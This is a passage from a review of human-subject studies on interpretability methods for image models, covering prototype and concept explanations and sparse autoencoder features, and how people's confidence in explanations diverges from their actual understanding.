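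Later work has concentrated on making each prototype represent one concept. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users mark a prototype as inconsistent and sort its patches into two concepts, which the network then learns as separate prototypes. The study tested this with 54 people, using images of birds, cars and pets. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people to look at a prototype and choose which of four marked regions in a new picture the network would match with it. This comes close to testing the similarity that Hoffmann and colleagues criticised, because the network's own match determines the right answer. But the task tests only whether people can predict one step towards the label. Someone could choose the right region every time and still not know which species the network will pick after adding up 2,000 scores.

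### Finding a feature without knowing the answer

Recent studies of concept explanations test whether people recognise a concept, but they too don't ask people to predict the network's label. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept with one of five candidates and described it in a word or two. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged how interpretable a network's concepts were. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked out the image that didn't belong among images of a concept.

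Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the new studies, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image models and collected 13,400 usable responses from 377 people. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it activated, and then clicked where they expected it to activate in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click, the median score was 86 for ViT-B, a classifier trained on labels, and 71 for DINOv2. When other participants described features in their own words, the models ranked in much the same order.

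Colin and colleagues had reason to avoid the older method, in which people choose which of two images activates a feature. When they repeated it with example images that carried almost no information about the feature, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50, apparently because they could rule out one image without knowing what the feature was.

Models whose embeddings separate broad categories as people do, such as animals from plants, tended to have features that people could locate and describe. Matching people's finer distinctions made no such difference, and neither did higher accuracy. The comparison covered only six models, but it hints that the large-scale geometry of an embedding affects how easily people can interpret its features.

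In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual scores for vision autoencoders, such as reconstruction error and sparsity. The scores did not agree with one another or with a test of whether a language model could predict a feature's activations from its description. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that people will understand the features, and it can't replace experiments with people.

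### Feeling sure

In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features (3.68 out of 5). But DINOv2 ranked last of the six models in how well people located its features and how much they agreed on what those features were.

Kim and colleagues found the same illusion when they asked people three times how well they understood the method. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task, and 3.5 after people saw their scores. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody wrote the opposite. Although the explanations had not let people reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, they wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as driving.

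Outside object recognition, *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) measured both accuracy and user ratings in one experiment. Participants checked whether a computer had aligned medical images correctly. They were right 55% of the time alone, 71% with an AI's verdict, and 68% with the verdict and an explanation. They nevertheless rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness, so ratings alone would have favoured the slightly less accurate version.

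Many studies collect only ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that written explanations of technical charts raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people, but their actual understanding may not have improved. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) connects such results with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. A simplified explanation of one answer can make people overestimate how well they understand the model's general behaviour.

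In the racing experiment, by contrast, the people who saw prototypes became better at anticipating the program's failures, but their reported confidence did not rise.
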